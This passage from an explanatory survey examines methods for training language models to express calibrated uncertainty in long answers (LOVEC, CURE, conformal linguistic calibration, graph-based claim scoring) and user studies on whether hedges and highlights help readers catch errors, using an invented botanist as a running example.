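A reader of this version would rightly be more careful. But a reader who could check only the least certain claims might start with the 50 percent sentence and leave the award until last, although it is almost certainly invented. The uncertainty about his birthplace is justified, but the wording wrongly limits the possibilities to two countries. Each percentage about his teams covers a correct name and one or two wrong ones, so the reader can't tell which to doubt.

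This is one example, and the model was small even for 2024. But it shows that a text can have a much lower calibration error than its unhedged counterpart and still lead a fact-checker to check the wrong claims.

### A score after every sentence

*LOVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, rather than to change the wording. A program can read such a score more easily than a phrase like "I believe". Another model could then turn the score into a verbal hedge, as in the method by Liu, Caciularu and colleagues described earlier.

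The reward for each sentence, before some rescaling, is:

reward = f × ln(c) + (1 − f) × ln(1 − c)

Here c is the model's score and f is a fact-checker's rating of the sentence, both converted to a scale from 0 to 1. For a sentence that is entirely true or entirely false, the reward is the same log score as before. Unlike the trivia reward, it covers every sentence in the answer. The fact-checker is a frozen copy of the model being trained, given evidence about the subject.

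Zhang and colleagues also tried DPO, the method LoGU uses to learn from pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair contain the same sentences, but their scores differ. The better answer has the fact-checker's ratings as its scores, and the worse one has random scores that differ from those ratings.

There were two kinds of test. In free-form tagging, the model writes an answer and scores its sentences as it goes. In iterative tagging, it receives a finished text and scores one sentence at a time, so methods can be compared fairly on the same sentences. The table shows the iterative results for Llama 3 8B on WildHallu, whose questions resemble those used in training, and on 183 biographies. "Error" is ECE-M, a measure that allows for partly correct text, from *Calibrating Long-form Generations From Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues). "Ranking" is the correlation between the order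 of the scores and that of the fact-check ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

| Method | WildHallu: error | WildHallu: ranking | Biographies: error | Biographies: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| LUQ (comparison with new answers) | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
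| DPO | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.66 |

The untrained model's error on WildHallu was far lower than LUQ's, but its scores were almost unrelated to whether the sentences were true. It may have given most sentences about the same score.

Compared with LUQ, the reward greatly improved the level of the scores but barely changed their order. The trained model is still useful because it needs no repeated answers and is about 20 times faster. When Zhang and colleagues averaged LUQ's estimates with the DPO model's scores, ranking quality on biographies rose from 0.67 in free-form tagging to 0.73, so repeated answers must contain some information about uncertainty that is missing from the model's own scores.

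One sample answer from the DPO model was about stiff person syndrome, a rare autoimmune disorder. The false statement that a lack of dopamine causes it scored 4, and the false statement that antibiotics are the usual treatment scored 2. The other sentences scored between 7 and 9. Another sample answer was about *Daubert*, a 1993 US Supreme Court decision on expert evidence. The false statement that the decision gave the job of evaluating such evidence to a panel of scientific advisers scored 8, and the later, correct statement that it gave the job to the trial judge scored 10.

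#### When one score covers several claims

Zhang and colleagues chose sentences as the unit because they read naturally and no other model is needed to split the text into claims. But the reader can't tell which part of a sentence is doubtful. "Elin Marsk was a botanist, born in Gothenburg in 1911" contains three claims, and only the year is wrong. In the fact-checking instructions, ratings of 4 to 6 are for sentences that mix accurate and inaccurate information, so this one might receive a 6.

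The reward would then be highest if the model also gave the sentence a 6. The model could give that score because it is sure of her profession and birthplace and nearly sure that the year is wrong, or because it thinks the whole sentence has about a 60 percent chance of being true. In the first case it knows exactly which claim needs a hedge, but the 6, like a blanket caveat, covers the whole sentence without marking that claim.

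Mixed sentences were common in FActScore's biographies, but the reward gives a model some reason to avoid them. If the model put the birth year in its own sentence and gave that sentence a score of 0 and the other a score of 10, it would earn nearly the maximum reward. Even the best possible score for the mixed sentence earns about −0.67. Zhang and colleagues found that answers stayed about the same length after training (averaging 131 to 134 words, compared with 134 before), but they don't report whether the sentences contained fewer claims.

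### Confidence in each claim before the answer

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes CURE, a method in which the model assigns confidence before it writes the final text. The model reasons about the question, lists atomic claims and gives each a confidence from 0 to 1. Another prompt then turns the claims that meet a confidence threshold, normally 0.8, into a readable answer with the scores attached.

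An example in their instructions is about the Haymarket Riot, which followed the police killing of strikers in Chicago in 1886. The claim that police killed "two" demonstrators has a confidence of 0.4 because sources disagree on the number, while the claim that they killed "several" has a confidence of 0.95. Only the vaguer claim would pass the threshold.

The training has three stages:

1. **Format.** The model imitates about 3,000 examples with corrected confidence scores. Reinforcement learning then rewards lists of claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the model's reasoning.
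2. **Calibration.** A fact-checking system labels the claims in the model's answers, and a larger model corrects the confidence scores without changing the claims. Supported claims should get more than 0.8, inconclusive ones about 0.5 and unsupported ones close to 0. DPO teaches the model to prefer the corrected version.
3. **Accuracy.** Reinforcement learning gives each claim a reward of 0.4 if it is true and −0.6 if it is false. The update skips the words and numbers that express confidence, so that this stage doesn't undo the previous one.

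The rewards in the last stage make a claim worth including only if it has more than a 60 percent chance of being true, so the model learns to leave out doubtful claims even before the threshold is applied.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The untrained model's confidence comes from the probabilities it gave to the words it wrote, and a reader would not normally see those probabilities.

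| Stage | LongFact: correct | LongFact: AUROC | Biographies: correct | Biographies: AUROC | Biographies: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.5% | 0.59 | 45.7% | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| After format | 83.7% | 0.60 | 49.2% | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| After calibration | 89.8% | 0.66 | 64.7% | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| After accuracy | 90.2% | 0.67 | 65.9% | 0.68 | 0.19 |

CURE's gains in accuracy are large. Another method, which rewards accuracy, detail and relevance but not confidence, reached only 47.1 percent on biographies and 79.4 percent on LongFact. Most of CURE's improvement on biographies came in the calibration stage, even though the training pairs there differed only in confidence.

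One explanation is that better confidence scores let the threshold remove more errors. Liu and Wang don't specify whether their accuracy figures were measured before or after the threshold was applied, so it is unclear how much this matters. Their calibration figures must include some claims below the threshold. After training, the smaller Qwen3-4B had an ECE of 0.26, and 24.6 percent of its biographical claims were correct. If every claim had a confidence of at least 0.8, the ECE would have been at least 0.55.

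The confidence scores improved less. On biographies, the trained Llama model's scores separated right claims from wrong ones no better than the untrained model's word probabilities. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was also higher than before training, which Liu and Wang attribute to the untrained model's uniformly low confidence and low accuracy. Qwen3-4B gained more, with its AUROC on biographies rising from 0.51 to 0.67. The training seems to have taught Llama to express as numbers a signal it already had, while also making its answers more accurate.

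The list is more useful than the finished answer for someone who wants hedges on the doubtful claims, because the finished answer omits those claims and attaches high scores to the rest. Setting the threshold to 0 would keep every claim and its score. Liu and Wang report that a lower threshold recovers more of the relevant facts but also introduces more errors.

### Could a model earn the reward with a blanket confidence level?

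A model that states the same confidence for every claim can score well under some of these rewards, but never as well as one whose confidence separates true claims from false ones.

| Method | What increases the reward | Effect of a blanket confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Band and colleagues | The reader gives the right answer a higher probability | Better than false certainty, worse than separating the claims |
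| Zhang and colleagues, reinforcement learning | A sentence's score is closer to its fact-check rating | The same |
| Liu and Wang, calibration stage | No reward; the model learns to prefer corrected scores | Loses whenever the claims include both true and false ones |
| Liu and Wang, accuracy stage | More true claims and fewer false ones | None, since confidence doesn't count |

The ten claims about Marsk, seven true and three false, show what log score a model gets when it gives every claim the same confidence. In the third row of the table below, the model has only a vague sense of which claims are wrong.

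| Confidence in the ten claims | Average log score |
|---|---|
| 99% on all ten | −1.39 |
| 70% on all ten | −0.61 |
| 80% on five claims, of which four are true, and 60% on five, of which three are true | −0.59 |
| 90% on the seven true claims and 20% on the three false ones | −0.14 |

Moving from near certainty to 70 percent confidence on every claim raises the score by 0.78. The model in that row has some ability to tell which claims are wrong (an AUROC of 0.62), but using it to vary confidence between claims adds only another 0.02. Unless a model can already identify its errors fairly well, the scoring gives it little extra reward for doing more than lowering its confidence on every claim.

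Liu and Wang saw a related failure when they tried to reward accuracy and calibration together. For each claim, the model earned a point for being right plus 1 minus the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome. About 95 percent of its confidence scores rose above 0.9, by which point roughly 84 percent of its claims were correct. Giving every claim 84 percent confidence instead of 100 percent would then have added only about 0.03 points per claim, while replacing a false claim with a true one, both at full confidence, would have added 2 points. The easiest way to score well was therefore to find more true claims and express high confidence in every claim.

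Sampling more answers per prompt and giving extra weight to the rarer false claims raised AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.62. Rewarding calibration alone did no better, at 0.60. Training on DPO pairs raised it to 0.65, and the accuracy stage then raised it to 0.67. Liu and Wang say DPO did better because the two answers in a pair make the same claims and differ only in confidence. Reinforcement learning compares several answers that make different claims, so an answer can win because its claims happen to be true.

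Zhang and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning, which gave better calibration and ranking than fine-tuning. Their reward depended almost entirely on confidence, with only a small bonus for true sentences. It used a log score, which penalizes false certainty much more harshly than a squared gap does. On WildHallu, the calibration error was 0.03 with the log score, 0.09 with a squared gap and 0.11 with a simple gap, while the ranking scores differed little, at 0.57, 0.55 and 0.54. Under the simple gap, a model does best to claim full certainty about a sentence that has a 60 percent chance of being entirely true and is otherwise entirely false. The squared gap doesn't reward this overconfidence, so it probably did worse than the log score because its penalties are milder.

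#### One level for each biography

Pooling claims from many biographies can raise AUROC merely because a model is more confident about famous people. Suppose a model writes two biographies of ten claims each and gets nine right in one and five right in the other. If it assigns 90 percent confidence to every claim in the first and 50 percent to every claim in the second, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.74, higher than CURE's on biographies. But all the claims within each biography have the same confidence, so the scores don't help a reader choose which of them to check.

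The trained models don't go that far, as the scores of 2 and 9 in the answer about stiff person syndrome show. But some of their success may come from recognizing unfamiliar subjects. When Zhang and colleagues averaged scores and ratings over whole biographies, the ranking rose from about 0.65 to between 0.77 and 0.78, although averaging also removes some noise. On WildHallu, hiding the scores of earlier sentences from the model lowered the ranking from 0.57 to 0.43 after reinforcement learning and from 0.60 to 0.52 after DPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier scores act as an anchor, helping the model focus on the current sentence. The scores may also partly carry over a general estimate of how well the model knows the subject, which would make them a weaker guide to errors within a single text.

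## Is a hedge better than a vaguer claim or an omission?

A hedge is better when the reader can check the claim or can use an answer that is only probably right. A vaguer claim is better when the reader needs only the general fact, and an omission does little harm when the detail is minor. Accuracy scores can't show which option is best, because all three can raise them. Experiments with readers help only a little. Most have measured trust or preference, and those that measured decisions tested confidence scores and highlighting, not vaguer wording or omission.

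### One birth year, four treatments

Suppose that a model thinks Elin Marsk was born in 1911 but isn't sure. The real year is 1914.

| Treatment | Text | What the reader learns | What the reader doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "Born in Gothenburg, probably in 1911" | The model's best guess, and that it may be wrong | Which other years are likely |
| Vaguer claim | "Born in Gothenburg in the 1910s" | A true but less exact date | That the model had a best guess and doubted it |
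| Omission | "Born in Gothenburg" | Nothing about the year | That the model left something out |
| Visual mark | "Born in Gothenburg in 1911", with "1911" shaded | The best guess, and that it may be wrong | Why the year is doubtful, and whether anyone checked the unshaded text |

A reader who wants to know whether Marsk was an adult during the First World War can rely on "the 1910s" without checking anything. A librarian who needs the exact year would do better with "probably in 1911", which at least gives a date to look up. Readers of the vaguer version also can't tell whether the model omitted the exact year because it was uncertain or because it seemed unimportant.

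Visual marks leave the prose readable and can show degrees of doubt. But *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a way to score short stretches of text, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked parts. Verbal hedges can also mislead this way, because a few hedged claims can make the plain ones look safer. Visual marks based on how consistently the model repeats a claim will also miss errors that it repeats every time, such as the misprinted date of Marsk's field guide.

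### Making a claim vaguer until it is reliable enough

A system can choose how vague to make a claim based on how much its own answers vary. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) does this for questions with short answers. A model answers each question 100 times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. The system starts a set with the most common answer and adds others in order of similarity. The second model then writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and none outside it.

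Suppose that 50 of the 100 answers put Marsk's birth in 1911, 15 in 1912, 20 in 1914 and 15 in 1935.

| Answers in the set | Share of all answers | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 50% | She was born in 1911 |
| 1911, 1912 | 65% | She was born in 1911 or 1912 |
| 1911, 1912, 1914 | 85% | She was born in the 1910s |
| All four years | 100% | She was born in the first half of the 20th century |

The system adds 1912 before the more common 1914 because similar answers are easier to describe in one claim. If a claim must cover at least 80 percent of the answers, the system will write "in the 1910s", which is true.

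To choose that threshold, the system tries different values on questions with known answers. For each value, a statistical test checks whether the error rate could be above a chosen limit, ε. The system uses a value that passes, which gives this guarantee:

P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the accepted risk that the test questions gave a misleading result. With ε at 0.3 and δ at 0.1, the threshold has at least a 90 percent chance of keeping the error rate at or below 30 percent. The guarantee covers the average over similar questions, so it doesn't show that any particular claim is true. It also depends on a lenient grader, which accepts any claim, however vague, that is relevant and consistent with the known answer.

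Jiang, Liu and Van Durme tested the method with Llama 3 8B on real search queries and on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Accuracy stayed close to the guaranteed minimum, which suggests that the claims were not much vaguer than they had to be. When its answers were vague enough, this small model scored higher than GPT-4o's 38.2 percent on SimpleQA, but GPT-4o had to give exact answers.

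One question was where the singer Pepi Litman was born. The model first answered Kyiv, which was wrong. The vaguer answer "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong. Removing "central or eastern" made the claim true, but it then fitted several cities, and a reader couldn't tell that the model had first answered Kyiv.

The method also did much better on SimpleQA than a system that declined to answer when its most common answer wasn't common enough. That comparison is hard to interpret because it matches the share of questions that system declined with the share of sampled answers that the method's claims covered. A system that declines 60 percent of questions still answers the other 40 percent exactly, while claims that cover 60 percent of the sampled answers may nearly all be vague.

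To measure what the vaguer answers lost, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme estimated how hard each claim was to predict from the question:

informativeness = −ln P(claim | question)

"In the 1910s" is easier to predict than "in 1914", so it scores lower on informativeness. That score fell steadily as the threshold rose. When the model was instead just told to make its answers less specific, it soon produced claims with little information.

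#### A model that rewrites claims

Sampling 100 answers for every claim takes a lot of computation, so Jiang, Liu and Van Durme also trained Llama 3 8B to rewrite claims directly, using 3,770 examples from the two sets of questions. The rewriter receives a claim and one of four confidence levels, from "guess" to "certain", and makes the claim less specific to match that level.

They applied it to atomic claims from biographies and checked the results against Wikipedia. All three trained versions raised the share of supported claims and followed the requested level more closely than untrained Llama did. But the rewriter's input doesn't include repeated answers, so it has to estimate how doubtful a claim is from the claim itself. The guarantee for short questions also doesn't automatically extend to these biographies.

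### Keeping only the most reliable claims

Another option is to score every claim and leave out the doubtful ones. The simplest score counts how many repeated answers to the same question support a claim. The score in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) also depends on which answers support the claim.

The model writes several answers, which are split into claims, and duplicate claims are merged. A network then links each claim to every answer that supports it. Here is an invented example with three biographies of Marsk.

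| Claim | Biography 1 | Biography 2 | Biography 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She was born in Gothenburg | Yes | Yes | No |
| She studied at Uppsala | Yes | Yes | No |
| Her thesis was on mosses | Yes | No | No |
| She taught in Paris | No | No | Yes |

The last two claims each appear once, so a simple count gives them the same score. But the thesis appears in a biography that mostly agrees with another one, while Paris appears in the odd one out. Closeness centrality, the measure that worked best, picks up this difference. In a connected network, it is:

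closeness = number of other points ÷ sum of the shortest distances to them

The network has eight points (five claims and three biographies), and each link has length 1. The distances from the thesis claim to the other points total 17, so its closeness is 7/17, or 0.41. For the Paris claim they total 21, which gives 0.33. The system would therefore drop the Paris claim first.

Compared with a simple count, closeness raised AUROC on biographies from 0.85 to 0.90 for GPT-3.5, from 0.84 to 0.86 for GPT-4 and from 0.83 to 0.87 for Llama 3 70B, using ten answers per person. These figures pool claims about 100 people, so closeness may work less well within one biography.

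Jiang, Ruan and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 write biographies using only the claims that scored above a threshold. Accuracy was 2 to 4 percent higher than with earlier methods. When they set the threshold so that 95 percent of the claims were true, the biographies contained 70 percent more true claims than those from the best alternative at the same accuracy. Part of the advantage comes from combining several drafts, which lets the final text include facts that the first draft left out.

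The finished biography doesn't show which claims the system removed. But the system could use the same scores to hedge instead, adding "probably" to claims below the threshold. Scoring the claims and deciding what to do with the doubtful ones are separate steps, so a better score would help with hedging as much as with omission.

### How vagueness and omission raise accuracy scores

Factual accuracy counts only plain claims, so very different treatments of the ten claims about Marsk can all score 100 percent.

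| What the model does | Plain claims | Factual accuracy | Exact facts stated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| States all ten claims plainly | 10 | 70% | 7 |
| Hedges the three false claims | 7 | 100% | 7 |
| Makes the three false claims vague enough to be true | 10 | 100% | 7 |
| Leaves out the three false claims | 7 | 100% | 7 |
| States only that she was a botanist | 1 | 100% | 1 |

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues score an answer with no claims as perfectly accurate, so they also report how much information each answer contains.

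Factual accuracy can favor a system that expresses uncertainty poorly. In LoGU, Yang and colleagues compared their full training with DPO alone. They write that a model trained only with DPO doesn't express uncertainty effectively, yet it had higher factual accuracy on biographies than the fully trained model.

| Model and training | Factual accuracy | Hedge precision |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuning and DPO | 65.4% | 80.7% |
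| Mistral-7B, DPO only | 68.7% | 76.6% |
| Llama3-8B, fine-tuning and DPO | 71.4% | 70.9% |
| Llama3-8B, DPO only | 74.8% | 62.4% |

The same problem affects other methods described earlier. CURE leaves out claims below a confidence threshold, and Band and colleagues attribute some of their model's gain in accuracy to less precise claims, so a higher accuracy score is not evidence of better hedging.

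A fairer comparison would set each system to give the same number of correct facts and then compare the errors. The evaluator also needs to measure specificity, because "born in the 1910s" and "born in 1914" each count as one fact. Hedged claims have to be reported separately so that a useful guess doesn't count the same as leaving the claim out.

### What readers prefer

In LoGU's human evaluation, three students with computer science degrees rated the helpfulness and fluency of Mistral-7B's answers to 100 questions. They found the answers most helpful when the model's training examples expressed uncertainty in about 20 percent of their claims, though those answers were slightly less fluent than the original model's. When that share was 60 percent, both ratings fell noticeably.

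These percentages describe the training examples. After training on the 20 percent examples, the model expressed uncertainty in 17 to 25 percent of the claims in its answers, depending on the question set (calculated from LoGU's counts). Most of these claims stated that the model didn't know something, so the ratings don't show how often readers want a word like "probably".

The students also rated answers whose claims were color-coded as correct, incorrect or uncertain, so they didn't have to find the errors themselves. The instructions told them that admitting uncertainty is generally better than giving wrong information on critical points. The ratings show which mix of claims people prefer when the errors are marked for them, but ordinary readers don't have that color coding.

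Readers also like visual marks. In two experiments with 208 people, *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) found that participants preferred and trusted a design that colored every phrase by its estimated accuracy, and said it made answers easier to check than plain text did. These are also ratings, and they don't show that people caught more errors.

Do and Geyer (2025) ran the experiment closest to this section's question in *Hide or Highlight*. They compared four ways of handling doubtful content: highlighting it, highlighting the more factual content, removing the doubtful content, and making it vague. They gave each of 148 participants four tasks, but they were testing which treatment builds trust. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier research that found removing incorrect information can increase trust. A filtered answer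 may deserve more trust if the filter works, but readers can't see whether the filter missed an error stated confidently.

### Do marks lead to better decisions?

Warren and colleagues tested labels, percentages and other indicators of confidence or sources with 5,151 people. The indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed, and the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. In separate interviews with eight people, some thought a confidence percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant how much of the answer was accurate. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer. A single score can therefore mislead readers even if it is well calibrated.

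*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment comparing a version of GPT-4o's advice that carried the same general disclaimer every time with a version that highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability. Warren and colleagues, summarizing what seems to be this experiment, write that highlighting made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but more likely to reject correct ones. It is unclear from their summary whether the highlights worked better than the disclaimer.

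Villavicencio and colleagues (2026) compared a score for the whole answer with more detailed displays. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before choosing yes or no. One group saw no uncertainty information, one saw a single score, one saw a diagram with a score for each argument, and one saw words shaded by the probability the model had given them.

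| Display | Accepted correct AI answers | Accepted wrong AI answers | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Score for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of these displays made people accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones, as a useful display would, and the differences in participants' own accuracy could be due to chance. Shaded words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 percent, possibly because the unshaded words looked safe, a risk *SpanUQ* warns about.

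Participants who saw the scores for each argument clicked a link on 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent for those who saw no uncertainty information, and they searched the web less often. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores instead of checking the answers.

These results don't rule out targeted marks. The three displays differed in how they estimated and presented uncertainty as well as in their level of detail, and the researchers deliberately didn't select responses with good confidence estimates. If a model assigns high confidence to its wrong answers, showing that confidence in more detail won't help readers find the errors.

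#### When most of the marks are right

Accurate marks helped readers in an experiment by Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, 2026). The researchers wrote documents about fictional companies, had GPT-5 answer questions about them, and inserted errors into many of the answers. Twelve people then took short, timed quizzes using the answers, with access to the documents. Each person tried four displays, for 960 trials in total.

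| Display | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences in one color | 84.4% |
| Different colors for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Two colors with explanations | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting beat no highlighting, but the differences among the three could be due to chance. Participants still tended to rank the displays with more information, including the one with explanations, as more useful. They also opened the documents less often with explanations than with two colors alone, though the evidence for this is weak.

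The highlights were far more accurate than models' own hedges. According to the published counts, the detector, which also used GPT-5, flagged all 104 sentences with errors and 19 others. That is 100 percent recall and 85 percent precision, against a base rate of errors of 17 percent. But the detector could compare each sentence with the source documents, which a model writing from memory can't do.

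In a final round, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels on half of the answers. Quiz accuracy was 78.6 percent on those and 90.0 percent on the rest. The two halves had different questions and this round always came last, so the gap may not be entirely due to the labels, but it suggests that misplaced labels can cancel much of the benefit of labeling.
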